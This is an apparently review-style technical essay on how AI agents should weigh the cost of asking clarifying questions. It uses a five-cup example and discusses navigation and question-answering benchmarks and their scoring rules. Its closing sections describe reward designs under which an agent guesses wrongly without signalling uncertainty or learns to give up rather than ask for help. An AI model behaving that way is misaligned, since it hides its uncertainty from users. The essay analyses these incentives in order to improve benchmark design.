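A guess is right one time in five, so it scores 2 points on average. If the robot asks "Is it on the counter?" and then guesses, it has a one-in-three chance of being right after a yes and a one-in-two chance after a no. It is therefore right 3/5 × 1/3 + 2/5 × 1/2 = 2/5 of the time, which is worth 4 points before deducting points for the question. With two well-chosen yes/no questions, the robot can identify the right cup if it is one of three, and otherwise has to guess between the other two.

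| Plan | Right cup | Expected score | If c = 1 | If c = 2.5 | If c = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 20% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ask one question, then choose | 40% | 4 − c | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Ask two questions, then choose | 80% | 8 − 2c | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Ask until certain | 100% | 10 − 2.4c | 7.6 | 4 | 1.6 |

"Is it the white one?" gives a robot fewer bits of information than "Is it on the counter?" But if the robot must choose right after hearing the answer, both questions are worth 2 points, because each raises its chance of success to 40%.

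### Looking only one question ahead

When each question costs 2.5 points, a robot that considers one question at a time will not ask, because the first question is worth only 2. It guesses instead and scores 2 on average. A robot that considered the whole series would ask until certain and score 4 on average. The one-step rule stops asking once the price c exceeds 2, but the full plan beats guessing until c reaches 8/2.4, or about 3.33. The one-step rule goes wrong because much of the first question's benefit comes through the second question, which is worth 4 points.

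A one-step robot makes a smaller error when its questions are better. "What colour is it?" has three possible answers and raises the chance of success to 60%, so it is worth 4 points alone. The robot would ask it at any price below 4 points, while the full plan of asking about colour and then location is worthwhile up to a price of about 4.44.

INVIGORATE and the grasping robot of Yang and colleagues search three steps ahead, which is enough for a small set of fixed questions. Open-ended language allows too many possible questions and answers for this kind of search. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' agent, REVOIR, uses a one-step estimate, which they call "tractable but myopic".

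*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent planning a morning of door-to-door rides for two vehicles. A person knows five facts that the records lack, and a solver can calculate the value of each. That value is the loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, that even the safest plan might suffer if the agent doesn't know whether the fact holds. A 25-minute limit on each ride has a value of 0 for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.141 for one that knows the other four facts. The value of one vehicle's return deadline falls from 0.353 to 0.007. An agent that chose its questions at the start by valuing each separately would leave out the ride limit. To catch it, the agent would have to recalculate the values after the answers came in.

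Current models barely make such distinctions. The four models that Tang and colleagues tested uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the best plan and 32% to 41% of the facts that did not.

REVOIR shows that a one-step rule can still choose good questions. In a text simulation of household cooking, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many. But each question lowered the score by only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference earned 1, so the test is better evidence of which questions REVOIR picks than of how it would behave if the deduction were large.

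Dong and colleagues raised the price of questions in a guessing game where their agent earned 1 point for identifying an animal and 10 for a disease. At prices of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 per question, the one-step rule beat the best tuned alternative. At 0.10 it scored 1.38 and the best alternative scored 2.28. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, worse than never asking, which scores zero.

The agent must have asked questions that lowered its score. Short-sightedness can't explain this, because it makes an agent stop too early. The agent probably asked too much because the rule relies on the language model's own probabilities, which Dong and colleagues found less reliable for diseases than for animals. If those probabilities lead the agent to overestimate what it will learn, it will ask too many questions even with a perfect formula.

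### When a mistake does harm, or is easy to fix

If the cups were five medicine boxes, and bringing a wrong one lost 10 points, guessing would score −6 on average. The first yes/no question would be worth 4 points instead of 2, and the full plan would beat guessing until c reached 6.67. Both limits double because the gap between success and failure grows from 10 points to 20. Dong and colleagues saw the same effect in their agent. At the same price per question, it kept asking for longer about diseases than about animals, continuing for several rounds after a confidence threshold would have stopped it.

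The robot might also be allowed to bring nothing and score 0, which is better than guessing. The full plan is then worth following only while c is below 4.17, and the one-step rule now favors a less informative question. If the robot asks "Is it on the counter?", it will still have two or three boxes to choose from. Guessing between two would break even on average and guessing among three would lose points, so the rule values the question at 0. It values "Is it the white one?" at 2 points, because a yes would let the robot deliver the box safely. A robot following the rule would therefore ask about the white box first, and if c were above 2, it would ask nothing and bring nothing.

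Mistakes that are easy to correct have the opposite effect. Suppose the robot brings the wrong cup, the user says "No, the green one on the table", and the robot goes back for it. If the correction and the second trip lose k points, guessing first scores 10 − 0.8k, while asking until certain scores 10 − 2.4c. Guessing is therefore better whenever correcting a mistake loses fewer points than asking three questions. That could easily be true for an assistant that only has to rewrite a sentence, but is less likely for a robot that has to cross the house.

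REVOIR's calculation includes the possibility that users will correct its answers. In a question-answering test, it asked fewer questions when users could make corrections, and it needed fewer clarifications overall, counting both questions and corrections, than the methods it was compared with.

The saving depends on users saying what was wrong. A person who says only "Not that one" leaves the robot with four cups to choose from. Tang and colleagues recorded 79 sessions with 19 people and found that after an incorrect plan, 43% of human replies left out the fact needed to fix it, compared with 7% for a standard simulated user. A robot tested on a simulated user could therefore learn to rely too much on corrections.

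### Prices taken from navigation texts

So far c has been the same for every question. *Ask When It Pays* sets a different price for each of its four types of question, based on how useful each kind of information seems to be in texts that people wrote about finding their way. The prices come from the following steps:

1. Collect 18,385 route instructions, dialogues and object descriptions, with equal numbers from five existing collections.
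2. Have a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, mark the clues in each text, using a fixed list of 17 kinds such as colour, room name and direction. The model also scores the importance of each clue, judges how far it would narrow the search, and ranks the clues.
3. Calculate the usefulness of each kind of clue from its average importance, how often the model judged it to narrow the search greatly, and how often it ranked first.
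4. Group the 17 kinds into the four types of question, average their usefulness and rescale the results into prices.

A failed episode scores 0. A successful one scores

exp(−sum of the prices of all questions asked)

so each question multiplies the score by a fixed fraction.

| Question type | Price | Score kept after one question |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | 0.103 | 90% |
| Region | 0.162 | 85% |
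| Appearance | 0.182 | 83% |
| Route | 0.240 | 79% |

Because the penalty for a question multiplies the score, it lowers the expected score more when the agent is already likely to succeed. A route question is worth asking only if it raises the chance of success by at least 27% of its current value, for example from 20% to about 25%. An agent that already has a 79% chance cannot gain from a route question even if the answer guarantees success. If the penalty were subtracted instead, as in the table of plans for the five cups, both agents would need to improve by the same number of percentage points.

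The prices are averages over texts and don't depend on the scene. If all five cups were red, asking about colour would not help the robot choose between them, but the price would still be 0.182. The price of an appearance question also combines clues that differ greatly in usefulness. The model rated clues to the target's identity as narrowing the search greatly in 90% of cases, but colour clues in only 13%.

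The prices depend partly on how the researchers chose to group and weight the clues. The paper describes route questions as deliberately the most expensive because their answers reveal the most. It evaluates every agent with only one set of prices, so it is unclear how much the results depend on them.

### What happened to the number of questions

The benchmark has 500 test episodes, of which 150 are easy, 200 medium and 150 hard. An instruction such as "Find a laptop" names only a category. The agent succeeds if it ends within 1.5 metres of the right object. It may make up to 20 decisions and ask up to ten questions.

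TANDEM, the paper's own agent, divides the work among three parts. A vision-language model uses eight camera views around the agent and a written memory of places visited and answers received to choose whether to ask, move or stop. If it chooses to move, it names a direction and a nearby place, such as a doorway. A second module finds that place in the camera view for that direction by selecting a square on an eight-by-eight grid. Conventional software then drives the agent there and avoids obstacles.

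The paper also tested four earlier agents, first with unrestricted questions and then under the same cost-aware rules as TANDEM. All the agents used the same 8-billion-parameter model. In each cell below, the first figure is for unrestricted questions and the second is for the cost-aware rules.

| Agent | Questions per episode | Success rate (%) | Score after prices (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 8.25 / 3.44 | 26.7 / 26.0 | 6.4 / 15.9 |
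| MapGPT | 8.87 / 3.28 | 15.9 / 16.5 | 3.6 / 10.2 |
| NavGPT | 9.02 / 3.21 | 14.8 / 14.3 | 3.1 / 8.9 |
| COIN | 9.06 / 2.61 | 18.6 / 13.0 | 3.7 / 9.2 |
| TANDEM | – / 3.57 | – / 35.3 | – / 21.4 |

Under the cost-aware rules, GTA asked less than half as many questions, and its success rate fell by only 0.7 percentage points, or three or four episodes out of 500. The success rates of MapGPT and NavGPT changed just as little. COIN, which comes from *Collaborative Instance Object Navigation*, lost 5.6 points. It went from 3.58 route questions per episode to none, so it probably needed some of that help.

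It is less clear that the agents learned to weigh a question's benefit against its price. The paper states that TANDEM's planner is given the relative prices, but the prompts printed in its appendix do not mention them. Those prompts contain general rules instead, such as not repeating a question that already has an answer and not asking when one direction is clearly best. They also include the instruction to "ask proactively, especially early". GTA's appearance questions fell from 1.73 to 0.24 per episode, but many of the dropped questions were probably repeats, because every appearance answer comes from the same description of the target. A rule against repetition could have removed those without any prices.

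TANDEM asked 2.32 questions per easy episode and 5.33 per hard one. Most of the increase came from confirmation questions, which rose from 0.05 to 2.60 as the number of similar objects grew. With a low penalty for confirmations, an agent doesn't lose too much of its score for checking when there are many distractors.

### Did TANDEM's questions pay for themselves?

When the researchers removed TANDEM's ability to ask questions, its success rate fell from 35.3% to 20.0%. The paper's formula penalizes an agent only for the questions it asks, so this version's score after penalties should also be 20.0%, but the paper reports 14.2%.

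A likely explanation is that the version without questions received a full description of the target at the start, and that the researchers penalised this as one appearance question and one region question. The two penalties add up to 0.344, which leaves 71% of the score, and 71% of 20.0 is 14.2. But the appendix does not mention such a penalty. For success within 3 metres, the same calculation gives 34.9%, which is close to the reported 34.2% but does not match it exactly.

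This detail determines how useful the questions appear. TANDEM's score with questions was 21.4%, which is 7.2 points above 14.2% but only 1.4 points above 20.0%. At the 3-metre threshold, the conclusion could reverse, because the version without questions succeeded in 49.2% of episodes, while the full agent scored 40.8% after the penalty for its questions.

Charging for the description is defensible, because it is information from the user whether or not the agent asks for it. But the version without questions also gains a description, so the comparison mixes two changes. Giving both versions the same short instruction and charging only for questions asked would test more directly whether asking is worthwhile at these prices.

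### One episode under three scores

Suppose the user wants the green cup on the table. The robot asks about colour, then location, and then asks "This one?", although the first two answers already identify the cup if the user is truthful. It travels one unit of distance and brings the right cup.

Ramrakhya and colleagues' efficiency score, ARS, is 0.5 for this episode because the third question was unnecessary. The exponential score is exp(−0.447) = 0.64, where 0.447 is the sum of the prices for appearance, region and confirmation. Under Zhou and colleagues' method, the questions would cost 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and travel would cost 1.0, for a total of 2.8. Their cost ratio would be 2.0/2.8, or about 0.71, though they apply it to averages over a whole test.

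Small changes to the episode show why the scores differ.

| Successful episode | ARS | Exponential score | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three questions, 1 unit of travel | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| The same without "This one?" | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Three questions, 5 units of travel | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| No questions, a lucky guess, 1 unit of travel | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under ARS, one extra question halves the score, however easy it was to answer. A lucky guess scores even lower because the robot skipped two questions. The exponential score depends only on the information the robot received, so a lucky guess gets a perfect score and a long walk doesn't affect it. The cost ratio includes every kind of effort, and a walk across the house soon counts for more than a question.

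None of the three rewards a check that might catch a mistake. If a user answers one question in ten wrongly, a robot that needs two answers is right 81% of the time. Under the exponential score, also asking "This one?" would be worthwhile if it raised that to about 90%. ARS would still count the question as unnecessary if K, the required number of questions, were set for a user who never errs.

### Paying for information or for the user's time

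The prices in *Ask When It Pays* rise with the amount of help an answer gives. This makes sense if the aim is to measure autonomy, meaning how much of the task the agent did by itself. An agent that reaches the laptop by following directions has shown less skill at navigation than one that found the way and only asked for confirmation.

A person answering the questions might rank them differently. Saying "It's green" takes about as long as saying "Yes", and one informative answer is less of a nuisance than several uninformative ones. With the five cups, the two kinds of price can favour opposite strategies:

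| Strategy | Average number of questions | Average exponential score | Average question cost (Zhou and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point at the cups in turn | 2.8 | 0.75 | 1.72 |
| Ask about colour, then location if needed | 1.8 | 0.73 | 0.98 |

Pointing takes one more question on average, but it does slightly better under the exponential score because confirmations carry only a small penalty. Zhou and colleagues penalise each interruption, so they strongly favour asking about colour and location, as most users probably would.

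Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use another measure in their question-answering test, where a message adds no burden up to a word limit and the burden then rises with length. This is closer to the time a person spends reading and writing, but it leaves out whether the person was busy. Dong and colleagues assign the same burden to every question and acknowledge that this simplifies mental effort. A benchmark could avoid some of the confusion by reporting information received and time taken separately, since an agent can improve one while worsening the other.

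### A price the user can change

Ramrakhya and colleagues had to train a separate policy for each question budget to suit users with different tolerances for interruptions. Singh, Weihs and colleagues (2022) trained one policy that adapts to different preferences in *Ask4Help*.

Their method adds a small network to an existing navigation agent without changing the agent itself. At each step, the network reads the agent's internal state and decides whether the agent or an expert should choose the next move. Help therefore means taking over the controls for a step, and the expert does not answer questions. The network's reward consists entirely of penalties:

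- 10 points for failing the task
- 1 point for the first request for help
- 0.01 points for each step the expert takes

To cover a range of users, Singh and colleagues varied the penalty for failure from 1 to 30 between training episodes and gave the network the current penalty as an input. A user can then change the penalty without any retraining. Raising the penalty for failure has the same effect as lowering the penalty for asking for help, because only their relative size matters.

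Help from an expert who takes 17 steps, about the average in one test, carries a penalty of 1.17 points. If the penalty for failure is 10 points, help is worthwhile when it raises the chance of success by about 12 percentage points. If the penalty for failure is 30 points, an increase of about 4 percentage points is enough.

When an agent had to find any object of a named category, help on 13% of steps raised its success rate from 52% to 86%. Singh and colleagues got different results from the same network by changing only the setting. Help on 4% of steps raised success by 16 points, and help on 17% raised it above 92%. An agent that received help at random times needed it on 41% of steps to pass 90%. In the harder task of putting a room back in order, help raised success from 7% to 90.4%, but the expert took 39% of the steps.

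During training, the expert was a program that knew the shortest path. When 11 people took its place in 131 episodes, the agent succeeded in 81.6% of them, compared with 87.7% with the program's help and 55.7% with no help. People often ended an episode when they could see the object but were still more than a metre away, which counted as a failure.

The same idea could work for clarifying questions. A robot trained on many values of c could learn to ask about the five cups when c is low and guess when it is high. Its designers would also need to choose how the penalty changes from one question to the next. Singh and colleagues penalize the first request most, assuming that interrupting someone is a burden but keeping their attention is not. Zhou and colleagues penalize each further question more than the last, because users get tired. Once a robot has asked one question, it might as well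 keep asking until it is certain under the first scheme, while under the second it needs a better reason for each further question.

### When guessing becomes the cheapest option

In the five-cup example, a price above 3.33 makes guessing the best plan. The robot will then be wrong four times in five without saying that it was unsure, so an observer can't tell it apart from a robot that failed to detect the ambiguity.

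At Singh and colleagues' lowest setting, the penalty is 1 point for failure and 1.01 for even a single step of help, so a network that minimises its penalties should let the agent fail rather than get help. That may suit a user who does not want to be disturbed for any reason, but the user would have to know that the setting has this effect.

The published reward for ESearch-R1 has a similar flaw. Zhou and colleagues list 1 point for success and −0.1 for failure, with costs subtracted at full weight. ESearch-R1's successful episodes had an average cost of 1.6, which would give them an average reward of −0.6. Giving up at once would score higher, at −0.1, so a more thorough optimiser could have learned to do that under this reward. The agent still succeeded in 61.5% of its tests, so training clearly did not push it that far. Perhaps the training scaled the costs differently, or the limits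 on how far the agent could drift from the imitation-trained policy prevented it.

A high penalty for each question can also keep an agent from learning how asking helps. If its early questions are mostly useless, reinforcement learning will make it ask less often before it has learned to use the answers. Training across a range of penalties reduces this risk, because the agent still gets to practise asking in the episodes where the penalty is low.

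One remedy is to lower the penalty for each question, though this can bring back the excessive questioning seen in Ask-to-Act. Another is to penalize wrong guesses and let the robot report that it found five cups and could not tell which one the user meant. If reporting scores 0 and choosing the right cup earns 10, guessing among the five is worse on average than reporting when a wrong cup loses more than 2.5 points.
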